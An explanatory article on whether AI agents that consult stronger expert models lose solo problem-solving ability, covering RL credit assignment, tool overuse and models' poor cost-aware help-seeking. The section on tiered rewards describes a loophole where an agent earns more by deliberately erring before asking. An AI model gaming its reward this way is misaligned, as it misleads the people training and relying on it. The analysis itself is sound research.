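# Dependence on expert models in AI agents: does consulting a stronger model erode an agent's own problem-solving?

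## What it means for an agent to depend on a stronger model

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, such as reading files, running programs or searching the web, and chooses each step based on the result of the last. Some agents can also ask a stronger model for advice during a task. The usual reason is cost, since a cheap model can do most of the work and an expensive one can help with the hard parts. The risk is that an agent that can always ask for help may learn less from its training than it would have alone, or even lose some ability it already had.

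For example, a small coding agent might have to fix a booking program that shows a meeting at 09:00 when a test requires 10:00. The agent twice edits the function that reads times, but the test fails the same way each time. It then asks a larger model, which replies that the function is fine, but the server stores times in UTC, so the program has to convert them to local time before displaying them. The agent adds the conversion and the test passes.

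Here, the executor is the small model, the agent that carries out the task. The expert, or advisor, is the larger model, which gives advice but takes no action itself. A consultation is one request and its reply. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies a different arrangement, in which agents let an expert act in their place and later take control back.

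### The four steps of a consultation

The executor has to decide to ask, write the question, receive the advice and act on it. Each step can fail while the others go well.

The weaker model usually has to decide when to consult the stronger one, which is difficult. In *Multi-Agents*, an account of experiments at the coding-agent company Cognition, Yan (2026) asks: "how does a dumber model know it's at its limits?" Cognition had let its fast coding model SWE-1.5 call a stronger one, but SWE-1.5 was too poor at judging when to call and what to ask. Developers can instead set a rule, such as one call on every task or a call whenever two sets of edits to the same code conflict. They can also give the decision to a separate system, as Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) did in *Ask Your Advisor*, using a small controller that looks at signs such as error messages and how far the work has got.

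The agent's question matters because the expert has only the information about the task that it receives. If the booking agent had sent only the failing test, the expert could not have seen how the server stores times. Yan reports better results from sending a full copy of the executor's working context with a broad question ("what should I do?"). In the product described in Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the executor doesn't write a question, because the product's server forwards the whole transcript.

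The stronger model's advice, which may be a plan or a correction, is added as text to the context that the executor reads before its next action. Sometimes the best reply is to tell the executor to read a file and ask again. Cognition found that when the executor has never opened the relevant file, the stronger model tends to make up theories instead.

After receiving advice, the executor follows it, adapts it or ignores it. The follow-through rate is the share of consultations after which the agent acts on the advice. Sowietzki and colleagues sorted their system's remaining failures on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, and found that the most common kind was relevant advice that reached the executor but didn't change what it did.

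### Reinforcement learning in brief

Whether consultations change what the executor can do depends on how developers train it. They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines the policy as the model being trained. The policy can be thought of as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next action, stored in the model's weights, which are typically billions of numbers.

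A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The reward is its numerical score, often 1 for success and 0 for failure, and in long agent tasks it commonly arrives only at the end. Training alternates between producing rollouts with the current policy and updating the policy's weights, as *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes.

One common family of methods compares several rollouts of the same task. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It gives rollout *i*, with reward *R*ᵢ, the score

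*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the booking agent makes eight attempts at its bug, and two pass while six fail. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt scores about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update makes the agent's actions in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. Every action in an attempt gets that attempt's score, whether or not it helped. When all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, as *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) notes for mathematics training.

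*EAPO* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) made consulting an expert one of the policy's actions, so training strengthened or weakened the habit of asking along with everything else the policy did. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) gives a formal account of tool-using agents in which the text a tool returns is not an action of the policy, and the update does not train the model to produce it. The same reasoning applies to an expert's advice. The booking agent would earn credit for asking and for adding the conversion, but it would get no direct practice at the reasoning that found the fault.

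### Three things that "dependence" can mean

Dependence can mean that an agent asks for help often. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a choice between answering a multiple-choice question themselves and losing points to get an expert's answer. At the largest penalty, even a correct expert answer scored lower than a wrong answer from the model. The models still asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials, depending on the model. This shows bad judgement about when to ask, but not how well the models do by themselves. Agents may also call for help often on easy problems. In *AdaTIR* (2026), where the helper was a code tool and not a model, an ordinarily trained agent called the tool 0.83 times per problem on a set of school mathematics questions. An agent trained to avoid needless calls reached its best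 accuracy on those questions with 0.02 calls per problem.

Uncritical adoption means that an agent accepts whatever answer it receives. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a calculator that returns 137 when the correct answer is 127. An agent that checked only the last digit would miss the error. The paper distinguishes three probabilities: that the model answers correctly without a suggestion, that it adopts a correct suggestion, and that it adopts an incorrect one. An agent that asks for help only once a week can still have a very high probability of adopting an incorrect suggestion.

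Finally, dependence can mean weak solo ability, which is a low success rate for the executor when no expert is available. An agent that asks sparingly and weighs advice well can still have weak solo ability, while one that constantly asks out of habit may be able to solve most tasks alone.

Overreliance means asking for help when the agent could have succeeded alone, or adopting wrong advice. Research on people who use AI systems defines it in nearly the same way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the typical definition as accepting incorrect output or delegating a decision inappropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the opposite fault, under-reliance, as rejecting correct advice. A weak agent needs help but is not overreliant if it consults only on problems it can't solve alone and rejects bad advice.

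### Erosion, forgone learning and the reliance gap

Three further terms describe what training with an expert does to solo ability.

- **Erosion:** solo ability after training with an expert is lower than it was before that training.
- **Forgone learning:** solo ability is lower than the same training without an expert would have produced.
- **Reliance gap:** the trained agent's success rate with the expert, minus its success rate without the expert.

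An agent can show any one of them without the others. The figures below are invented success rates for three agents that all start at 40%.

| Agent | Alone, before training | Alone, after training with an expert | Alone, after the same training without one | With the expert, after training with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 35% | 35% | 35% | Erosion only |
| B | 40% | 45% | 55% | 45% | Forgone learning only |
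| C | 40% | 50% | 50% | 70% | Reliance gap only |

Agent A had a bad training run that would have harmed it with or without an expert. Agent B improved, but it would have improved more by training alone, and by the end the expert's advice adds nothing to its score. Agent C learned everything it would have learned by training alone, and the expert's advice raises its score by another 20 points. Any agent with a useful expert will score higher with advice than without it, so this gap in C's scores is not a defect.

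The case of agent A should be rare, because training normally helps. If training without an expert would have left an agent at least as good as it started, then an agent whose ability has eroded has also forgone learning. But an agent can forgo learning without any erosion, and this is easier to overlook because its solo score can still go up.

Experiments have found that these quantities differ in practice, though in most of them the helper was a tool. The exception is a study by Song and colleagues, who trained a small reasoning model on mathematics with a larger model as expert and then tested it alone. Its average score was 42.53 before training, 59.16 after training without the expert and 64.07 after training with it, so using the expert neither eroded the model's own ability nor held back its learning. Their method gradually withdrew the expert during training, so the result may not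 hold if the expert stays available throughout.

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained models with search and code tools and then tested them without the tools. Their larger model scored 91.4 on school mathematics, compared with 91.6 before training, and its scores on other general benchmarks changed as little. They conclude that their method "does not create tool dependence". The results support this for erosion on those benchmarks, but comparing a model with itself before training can't show whether it would have learned more without tools. That requires a second model that goes through the same training without them. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) trained such a model to study a tool that crops and enlarges images, and found that the two models were almost equally accurate without the tool. *Training the Whole Agent, Not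 Just the Model* (2026) found that a trained coding agent did rely on its specially adapted tools and automatic feedback. Removing them without changing the agent's weights cut its success rate by up to 7.7 percentage points.

### Why a model does not get rusty

Consulting an expert can erode an executor's own problem-solving ability only if training updates the executor's weights. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so an executor that has consulted an expert ten thousand times can solve a fresh task alone as well as it could before the first request. A person, by contrast, may become worse at finding the way after letting a navigation app plan every journey.

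During use, the agent's context changes, and its choices change with it. Advice in the context can lead the booking agent to focus on time zones for the rest of the task. An agent that can ask for help may stop after one failed edit when it would otherwise have tried five. That can lower the quality of its own work in that run, but the effect ends when the context does. Erosion becomes possible if a developer later trains the executor on records of its consultations, because training changes its weights.

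A large reliance gap can arise without any training. Sowietzki and colleagues trained neither the executor nor the expert. The executor solved 18.0% of the SWE-bench tasks alone and 48.0% when it received advice at moments the controller chose, while the expert alone solved 62.0%. The 30-point gap between the executor's two scores measures how much the advice helped a weak executor, which lost no skill.

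### Why solo ability matters when help is at hand

The expert may be unavailable. Anthropic lists error codes for an advisor that is overloaded, rate-limited or too slow to answer, and in each case the executor continues without advice. Consultation also costs money. In the experiment by Sowietzki and colleagues, advice raised the cost of the SWE-bench tasks from $11.48 to $22.09. Help can also do harm. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) warns that an unnecessary tool call can bring in misleading information that overrides correct reasoning. An executor with little ability of its own would struggle to notice an expert's mistakes.

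A high score with the expert present can hide an agent's dependence on it. On BrowseComp, a test of hard web research, the small model Haiku scored 41.2% with the larger Opus as advisor and 19.7% alone, according to the results published with Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026). A reader who saw only the first score could overestimate Haiku's solo performance by a factor of two. The two scores together show the reliance gap, but not whether training caused any of it. To find that out, a tester also needs the agent's solo score from before training and the solo score of a twin that trained without the expert.

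## How training can teach an agent to ask before it tries

A weak agent in training can often raise its score fastest by asking the stronger model. If it learns to ask at the start of every task, it stops attempting tasks alone and loses the practice that would have improved its solo ability. A short calculation shows when training leads to this habit.

### Asking or trying

Suppose that at the start of each task the agent either asks the expert, with probability *p*, or works alone. It succeeds with probability *h* if it asks and *s* if it doesn't. Success earns 1, failure earns 0, and a consultation costs *c* whether or not the advice works. The expected reward is

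*p*(*h* − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*s*.

A small increase in *p* changes the average reward by (*h* − *c* − *s*) times the increase. Training therefore pushes the agent to ask more often whenever *h* − *s*, the amount advice adds to the success rate, is greater than *c*, the penalty for asking. With *s* = 0.2, *h* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.1, an attempt with advice earns 0.7 on average and an attempt without it earns 0.2. Training would favour working alone only if the agent succeeded more than 70% of the time without advice.

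In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition for tool calls. They point out that training usually rewards only the final answer, so calls carry no penalty. A call is then worth making even if it adds only one success in 10,000 attempts.

*h* and *s* can differ widely. On software-repair tasks, Sowietzki and colleagues measured a 30-point gain from advice. They trained their controller on success minus a penalty per consultation, set so that consulting at every opportunity lost it about a tenth of the reward for a solved task. The gain from advice would easily outweigh even that full penalty. The same holds for a more capable executor. On a customer-service benchmark, their executor solved 72.5% of tasks alone, and advice closed about 81% of the gap to the expert's 98.3%, raising its success rate to about 93%. They left the executor's weights fixed,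 so these figures show the incentive that training would create, not its result.

How fast training changes an agent's habit of asking depends on how often it already asks. If the policy sets the probability of asking, *p*, through an adjustable number *θ*, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*)), the simplest form of reinforcement learning changes *θ* in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*)(*h* − *c* − *s*). The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the agent asks half the time, but only about 0.05 at *p* = 0.95 and 0.01 at *p* = 0.01, so an agent that almost always or almost never asks is slow to change. *xRouter* (2025), which trained small models to pass questions to larger ones, had trouble getting Qwen3-4B to ask. The model kept reasoning at length by itself even when trained to call other models. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), where people provide the help, the reward includes a condition designed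 to stop agents from learning never to ask.

### What happens to practice

Let *k* be the agent's skill at some part of the task, such as tracing where a wrong time comes from. The learning signal for that skill is the effect of a small improvement in *k* on the expected reward:

(1 − *p*)·d*s*/d*k* + *p*·d*h*/d*k*.

The first term represents solo practice, and it shrinks to zero as *p* approaches 1. At *p* = 0.95, its weight is one twentieth of what it is for an agent that never asks.

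The second term is what the agent learns while using advice, which may or may not help it when it later works alone. After the expert explains that the server stores times in UTC, the booking agent still has to find the right line and write the conversion, so it practises both. It gets little practice at diagnosis, because being better at diagnosis would hardly improve its results once it has the answer. The agent is therefore likely to end up weakest at whatever the expert does for it.

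Some learning does carry over to working alone. Song and colleagues' mathematics model could consult an expert only during training, and it did better alone than a model trained without one. In *RelayLLM*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small models that could have a larger model write short stretches of a solution. On easier benchmarks, these small models beat the comparison models even without the larger model's help.

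GRPO compares several rollouts of one task, so the number of solo attempts among them matters. The table gives the chances for a group of eight rollouts when *s* = 0.2.

| Probability of asking | Average number of solo attempts | Chance of no solo attempt | Chance of at least one solo success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.4% | 57% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 17% | 28% |
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 66% | 8% |
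| 0.99 | 0.08 | 92% | 2% |

At *p* = 0.95, two in three groups contain no solo attempt, and only about one in thirteen contains a solo success that training could reinforce.

The rare solo attempt also tends to score badly. For example, a group might have seven attempts that use advice, six of them successful, and one that works alone. The solo attempt fails four times in five. When it fails, GRPO gives it a score of −1.61 and each advised success +0.58. When it succeeds, it gets only +0.63, because most of the group succeeded too. On average, then, training on a solo attempt makes future solo attempts less likely.

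Training responds to the agent's current solo success rate, not the rate it could reach with practice. Suppose extended solo practice would raise that rate from 20% to 90%. The agent would then earn 0.9 alone, compared with 0.7 with advice. But at 20%, every update favours asking, and the more the agent asks, the less solo practice it gets. Whether it learns to work alone depends on whether its solo rate passes 70% before *p* gets close to 1.

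This can lead to forgone learning, but it does not by itself cause erosion. Erosion requires an update that raises *h* while lowering *s*. For example, the agent might learn to skip its own investigation because the advice usually covers what it would have found. When *p* is near 1, the reward gives almost no incentive against such a change.

An agent can also learn a different *p* for each kind of task. On tasks it already solves reliably, even a small penalty for asking makes it better to work alone, so the damage should fall mainly on tasks the agent can't yet do but could have learned. The training data matters for the same reason. *xRouter* added small talk and simple factual questions to its training data because a model that never sees questions it can safely answer may come to rely too much on delegation.

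### One score for the whole attempt

The calculation so far assumes one consultation per task. Real agents can ask several times, and common training methods give every action in a rollout the same score. Suppose that the booking agent's two successful attempts each contain two consultations. The first identifies the time-zone problem. In the second, the agent asks whether the finished fix looks right, after the test has already passed. Both consultations get +1.73. The six failed attempts never reached a finished fix, so none of them contains the second kind. Training therefore reinforces a consultation that didn't contribute to the success, because it tends to come after success.

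If an unneeded call appeared equally often in good and bad attempts, its positive and negative scores would cancel on average. Training would then not reinforce the call, but it would not remove it either unless calls were penalized.

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for search agents, whose rollouts can contain dozens of tool calls. A single score gives too much credit to irrelevant actions in successful rollouts and too little to useful ones in failed rollouts. *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) finds the same weakness when one model delegates work to others, because the final result gives no separate feedback on early choices about which model to call. Both papers replace the single score with separate credit for each turn.

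Shared scores can also push the other way. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses a variant of GRPO for agents that take many turns, and derives a simple rule for whether an update encourages tool calls overall. The net credit for tool calls is proportional to

(tool-call tokens per turn in correct attempts) − (tool-call tokens per turn in incorrect attempts),

where a token is a word or piece of a word. If failed attempts contain more tool use per turn, the net credit is negative, even when most attempts succeed and many of the calls worked.

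The paper describes training a model with three billion parameters on mathematics with a code tool. The model's accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a comparison model without tools. It kept calling the tool about as often, but a growing share of its calls failed to run. Because it tended to retry after an error, failed attempts contained many calls, and the training update discouraged every call in those attempts, including retries that had worked. Failed attempts were also longer, so they counted for more in the update.

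The same could happen with an expert. If an agent asks mostly when it is stuck, its consultations will come mostly in failed attempts, and training may teach it to stop asking when it needs help. An agent that asks at the start of every task runs less risk of this, because its successes and failures both include a consultation.

Penalising calls causes a problem under group scoring that *AdaTIR* terms sign reversal. Suppose all eight attempts at a task succeed, and one of them made a call that carries a penalty of 0.1. It gets a reward of 0.9 and the others get 1.0. GRPO converts the 0.9 into a score of −2.65, as though the attempt had failed badly. A penalty of 0.001 would give the same score, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. So when every attempt succeeds, even a tiny penalty strongly discourages calls, and it can destabilise training. On harder tasks, differences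 in success outweigh the same penalty.

### Tool calls multiply when only the answer counts

The best-documented case of tool calls increasing during training involves a Python interpreter rather than an expert model. Zeng and colleagues first fine-tuned models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on worked examples of tool use. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer and allowed up to 16 turns with the tool. As training went on, they counted tool turns on 60 problems from AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. The 7B model went from 2.2 turns per problem to 6.8, and the 3B model's use rose especially fast.

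Hard problems may need more calls. To account for this, the researchers estimated a reasonable upper bound for each model before reinforcement learning by taking the largest number of calls it needed to answer each problem correctly and averaging over problems. The trained models consistently exceeded this bound. The comparison is suggestive but not decisive, because reinforcement learning also made the models more accurate, and problems that only the trained model can solve may require more calls than the earlier model ever needed.

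Their second experiment is stronger evidence. They continued training the finished models but subtracted 0.05 from the reward for a correct answer for each call made. On three mathematics tests, the 7B model's average fell from 5.1 tool turns to 1.7, while its accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The 32B model went from 2.8 turns to 1.1 and became slightly more accurate. Most of the dropped calls had evidently added little, but some may have mattered, because the 7B model's score on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 40.0% to 35.8%.

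The habit also shows up on easy problems. Zeng and colleagues tested four models trained with reinforcement learning to use tools, on school arithmetic problems that each model usually solved without help. The models made 1.42 calls per problem on average, and access to the tool lowered their accuracy from 93.2% to 89.9%. Here *h* is below *s*, so training on these problems should have discouraged calls. The models most likely carried the habit over from harder problems. But reinforcement learning can't be the only cause of overuse, because six open models without this training also made 0.86 calls per easy problem and lost even more accuracy. Zeng and colleagues attribute part of this overuse to models underestimating what they know.

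Training could push an agent towards asking an expert more strongly than towards using an interpreter. An interpreter runs a calculation that the agent has already worked out how to set up, while an expert can also supply the plan. Getting the plan from an expert would widen the gap between *h* and *s* and leave the agent less of the reasoning to practise.

### An older version of the problem

Research on classifiers ran into a similar problem before language-model agents existed. In *learning to defer*, a classifier can either label a case itself or hand it to an expert, usually a person. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) trains the classifier and the decision to hand over together. Let *d* be 1 for a case that the classifier hands over and 0 otherwise. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

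(1 − *d*) × (the classifier's loss) + *d* × (the expert's loss).

Once the classifier hands over a case, improving its own answer no longer reduces the loss. The factor (1 − *d*) has the same effect as (1 − *p*) in the learning signal above.

Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) note in *Who Should Predict?*, under the heading "Underfitting The Target", that the classifier may make many errors on the cases it hands to the expert. The effect can be computed from their loss, which is −2 ln(*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*) when the expert is right about a case. Here *p* is the probability of handing the case over and *s* is the classifier's chance of being right if it doesn't. With *p* = 0.95, raising *s* from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the loss by only 0.07. For a classifier that can't hand cases over, the same improvement lowers it by 3.0, about forty times as much. To fix this, they add an ordinary training loss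 on every case, including those that go to the expert.

Lost practice is one reason such classifiers underfit. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, trace the problem to another, the loss function. With a single expert, the problem appears when the loss includes a penalty for handing over. With several experts, it appears even without that penalty, because the loss adds a term for every expert who is right, and together these terms obscure the signal about the correct label. When they gave a small image classifier additional experts on dog breeds, both the classifier and the whole system became less accurate, although the experts as a group knew more.

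The parallel with agents is limited because a classifier that defers gives up the whole case, while an agent that asks for advice still has to carry out the task. The agent can learn from advised work through the second term of the learning signal, which has no equivalent for the classifier.

### A small agent with GPT-5.1 on call

*Teaching Agents to Ask for Help*, an undated project write-up, describes an agent that learned to ask before trying. Its developers used GRPO, with 128 rollouts per step, to train Qwen3-4B on 53 tasks in simulated workflow software from the Agent World Model, a collection of artificial websites. A typical task is to create a workflow with a given name and leave it in draft. The agent could consult GPT-5.1 up to three times per task.

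When every rollout had access to the expert, the agent improved quickly but learned to "always ask first". Its average reward in steps 11 to 17 was +0.19, compared with −0.22 for an agent without an expert. The same base model resisted calling other models in *xRouter*, so the base model alone doesn't determine which habit an agent picks up. The two projects differed in many ways, including the tasks and what the helper knew.

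The developers next withheld the expert from half of the rollouts. The agent did better early on, but by step 16 the version with no expert had overtaken it. In the solo rollouts, 85% to 87% of attempts failed because the agent couldn't format a tool call correctly. Solo practice teaches little to an agent that almost never succeeds alone, because there are hardly any successes to reinforce.

Their most successful run varied the share of rollouts with an expert, from six in eight at the start to two in eight at the end. It also told the agent to try first and paid different rewards for different routes to success:

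- 2.0 for completing the task alone
- 1.3 for trying, hitting an error, asking and then succeeding
- 0.8 for asking at once and then succeeding
- 0.1 for an incomplete task
- −1.0 for a badly formatted tool call

With *s* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.8, and leaving formatting errors aside, three strategies earn the following on average.

| Strategy | Calculation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask at once | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.66 |
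| Work alone and never ask | 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.48 |
| Try first, ask after failing | 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × (0.8 × 1.3 + 0.2 × 0.1) | 1.25 |

Trying first scores much higher than asking first if the agent notices when it has failed and the expert is as useful after a failed try as before one. Agents often don't notice their failures, and this is where the tiered penalties help most. With a flat penalty of 0.1 per consultation, trying first would score only 0.76 against 0.70 for asking first, and the agent would have to notice about 89% of its failures for trying first to come out ahead. With the tiered penalties, it needs to notice only about 23%.

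The reward tiers also give the agent some incentive to solve problems alone. In a group with two solo successes, five rescued attempts and one failure, GRPO gives the solo successes an advantage of +1.23 and the rescued attempts about −0.05. Training therefore reinforces what the agent did when it succeeded alone and has little effect on what it did in failed attempts that the expert rescued.

They have a loophole, though, because an agent that makes a deliberate error and then asks earns 1.06 on average, compared with 0.66 for asking straight away. A real attempt still earns more at *s* = 0.2, but on tasks the agent can never solve alone, a deliberate error earns just as much.

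In this run, the share of rollouts that completed the task rose from 5.5% to 44.5% over 29 steps. The developers changed the instruction, the rewards and the supply of experts together, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the rewards. The expert was also unusually helpful, because it had worked out from the code that checks for success exactly what the finished database should contain. Few real advisors would have that information. The write-up also gives conflicting figures for the run without an expert. One part gives 22 completions and a reward of +0.05 at the final step, while another gives a peak of about five completions and a reward that was never positive.

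The write-up's evidence that the agent became more independent is weaker still. It reports 635 solo completions by the end, 1,115 cases of asking at once, and 272 of asking after an error. These are running totals, so they are weak evidence of how the finished agent behaves. They also add up to 2,022, but no step had more than 57 completions, so the run can't have produced more than 1,653. And by the project's schedule, about 1,600 of the 3,712 rollouts had no expert to ask. A solo completion in one of those rollouts doesn't show whether the agent would choose to work alone when it had a choice.

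Huang and colleagues also used tiered rewards, but based them on the results of a whole group of attempts at the same problem. If any attempt solved the problem without the larger model, every solo success earned 1.5. If only attempts that called the larger model succeeded, each attempt that hadn't called it lost 1.0. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 42.5% to 49.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, and the larger model wrote only 1.07% of the tokens. The small model could still have asked for help on every problem, since ten tokens from the larger model in each thousand-token solution would give about the same share.

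Their scheme could also strengthen the habit of asking in an agent that already has it. If the agent asks in 95% of attempts (*p* = 0.95) and succeeds in 20% of its solo attempts (*s* = 0.2), about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no solo success. The scheme treats nearly all of these groups as problems that need the larger model and deducts a point for any solo attempt in them, even though the agent could have solved one in five alone.

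## Whether models ask for help when it pays

Rewards can push an agent towards asking for help too often or too rarely. To judge which of these a trained model does, we need a standard for when asking is worthwhile. By that standard, many models ask for help on single questions when it can't be worthwhile, while in long tasks models often carry on without help they need.

### The expected-score rule and regret

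Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, whether it comes from the model or the expert. The model has a probability *z* of being right alone, the expert has a probability *a* of being right, and a consultation costs *c* either way. Answering alone earns *z* on average and consulting earns *a* − *c*, so the model should ask when

*a* − *c* > *z*.

Reinforcement learning makes the same comparison, but uses the agent's average success rate over many tasks. Here *z* is specific to each question, so a model that estimates it accurately will consult on hard questions and answer easy ones itself.

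Regret is the expected score that a model loses by departing from the rule:

regret = max(*z*, *a* − *c*) − (expected score of the model's choice).

The table works this out for an expert who is right 80% of the time.

| Chance of being right alone | Cost of asking | Expected score from asking | Better choice | Regret of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.60 | Answer alone | 0.10 |
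| 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.60 | Ask | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 1.6 | −0.80 | Answer alone | 1.20 |

In the last row, even a correct expert answer scores 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, less than the 0 for a wrong solo answer. Recognizing that asking is a mistake here therefore requires no estimate of the model's accuracy or the expert's.

### Paying for help at a guaranteed loss

A study by You and colleagues used this kind of case to test seven open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model received 2,291 multiple-choice questions under 54 sets of terms, which combined three expert accuracies (60%, 80% and 95%), three fixed fees (up to 0.2 points) and six waiting costs (up to 1.5 points). The model replied with a digit from 1 to 4 to answer, or 5 to consult the expert. To estimate *z*, the researchers asked the same questions in a separate prompt that didn't mention an expert, then adjusted the model's answer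 probabilities to match its real accuracy on other questions.

At the highest waiting cost, where asking guaranteed a loss, the models asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. The rule never favours asking at a waiting cost of 0.8 either, because asking a 95% accurate expert would earn only 0.15 on average, while a blind guess among four options earns 0.25. The models asked on 20.3% to 96.2% of those trials. Introducing a waiting cost of 0.1 should have reduced asking by 10 to 16 percentage points, but it increased asking by 12 to 14 points in four of the models.

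The models used some information about their own chances of being right but largely neglected the expert's. With no penalty for waiting, they asked for help on 38.3% to 97.9% of the questions they were least sure of, and on 0% to 52.0% of those they were surest of. When asking carried no penalty and the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, the models should have asked 42 to 72 percentage points more often under the rule. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6.

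The researchers had picked models that asked between 5% and 95% of the time when an 80% accurate expert was free, which excluded any that almost never ask. They also tested a wider set of 46 models from nine developers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. At the highest cost, 28 of the 46 clearly asked more than 5% of the time, including 16 that asked more than half the time. The data for the other 18 are consistent with asking rarely or never, so the failure is common but not universal.

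### Why the models choose badly

Part of the trouble is that the models often failed to combine accuracy and cost into an expected score. You et al. gave the seven models problems that stated only the probability of being right alone, an expert's accuracy and a cost, with no question to answer. The models chose the better action on only 58.5% to 69.0% of these problems, where always making the same choice would score 50%. When the prompt supplied both expected scores, they chose correctly on 83.4% to 99.7%. All seven could pick the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time.

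Calculating the expected score for the models didn't solve the problem on real questions. Even when the prompt stated the expected score from asking, adding a small penalty for it made all seven models ask more often. In a further test of three of the models, showing a table with both expected scores lowered their accuracy when answering alone by 6 to 36 percentage points under the original wording. The net effect on their scores ranged from a loss of 0.265 points per question to a gain of 0.026.

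Wording also affected how often models asked for help. When consultation carried no point penalty, adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds increased asking in five of the seven models, by as much as 23 percentage points. In another test, Phi-4-mini-instruct was given the expected delay in a server status message, and each second deducted 0.01 points. As the delay grew to 20 seconds, its rate of asking fell from 68.6% to 29.7%, but at 150 seconds the rate was 70.8%. These models seem to react more to the mention of a penalty or a wait than to its size.

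The models could not reason before deciding, because the researchers switched reasoning off and read each decision from the first word of the reply. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested whether reasoning helps. Their models made predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then either acted on them or handed the case to a person. The prompt included an estimate of the prediction's accuracy. The penalty for an error was four times the penalty for handing over, so the right policy was to hand over whenever the estimated accuracy was below 1 − 1/4, or 75%.

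| Condition | Correct choices, Qwen3.5-9B | Correct choices, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning might therefore also make models ask for help less often when asking guarantees a loss. It is unlikely to prevent every mistake, since Qwen3.5-9B still chose wrongly about one time in five when given the costs and the likely accuracy.

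DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also found that models differ widely in how readily they hand over cases by default. GPT-5-mini handed over half its cases when its likely accuracy was 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so when its likely accuracy was 91%. Neither size nor model family predicted this threshold, so a developer has to measure it for each model.

### Training the choice or moving it outside the model

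You and colleagues also tried to train better choices with a method they call confidence-anchored payoff training, or CAPT. If *q* is a smoothed measure of how strongly the model leans towards asking, CAPT maximises the average of

*q*(*a* − *c*) + (1 − *q*)*z*.

This has the same form as the expected reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that CAPT fixes *z* at its value before training and penalises changes to the model's answers. Training therefore changes when the model asks for help, but hardly changes what it can do alone. Solo accuracy moved by no more than one percentage point across the three trained models. This protects against erosion, but it also means the model doesn't learn to answer anything new.

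The researchers compared CAPT with two alternatives. One trained on examples of the correct choice, and the other set a graded target for how strongly to lean towards asking. On new questions with similar terms, the three methods cut regret by 59% to 87%, from at least 0.100 points per question to at most 0.041.

However, the trained models were less consistent. A model should make the same choice when offered an 80% accurate expert for 0.1 points or a 90% accurate one for 0.2, because both consultations are worth 0.7 points. The researchers asked each question with groups of three equivalent offers. The share of groups in which a model's choices differed rose from 5–10% before training to 11–31% after.

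A model can be consistent by ignoring the terms. The researchers trained one version of Qwen3-4B with the terms scrambled, so that they no longer matched the correct choices. This version was inconsistent in fewer than 1% of groups, because its choices hardly changed with the terms. It still cut regret by 56%, compared with 80% for CAPT on the same model. Much of CAPT's improvement may therefore come from a better general habit of when to ask, rather than from weighing the expert's accuracy against the cost.

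DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got cleaner results by training Qwen3.5-9B on written-out calculations of the expected cost. The trained model chose almost perfectly, even on film recommendations, which were not in its training data. But the prompt still gave the model the likely accuracy of its prediction. The training had not taught it to estimate this itself. Without the figure, it made one up, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%.

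A developer can also let an outside program decide when the model asks for help. In a separate experiment, You and colleagues let eight models answer trivia questions or consult Qwen3-32B, whose stated accuracy was 64%. They compared each model's choices with those of a program that applied the expected-score rule to the same stored answers. The program scored 0.180 to 0.273 points more per question than the models did.

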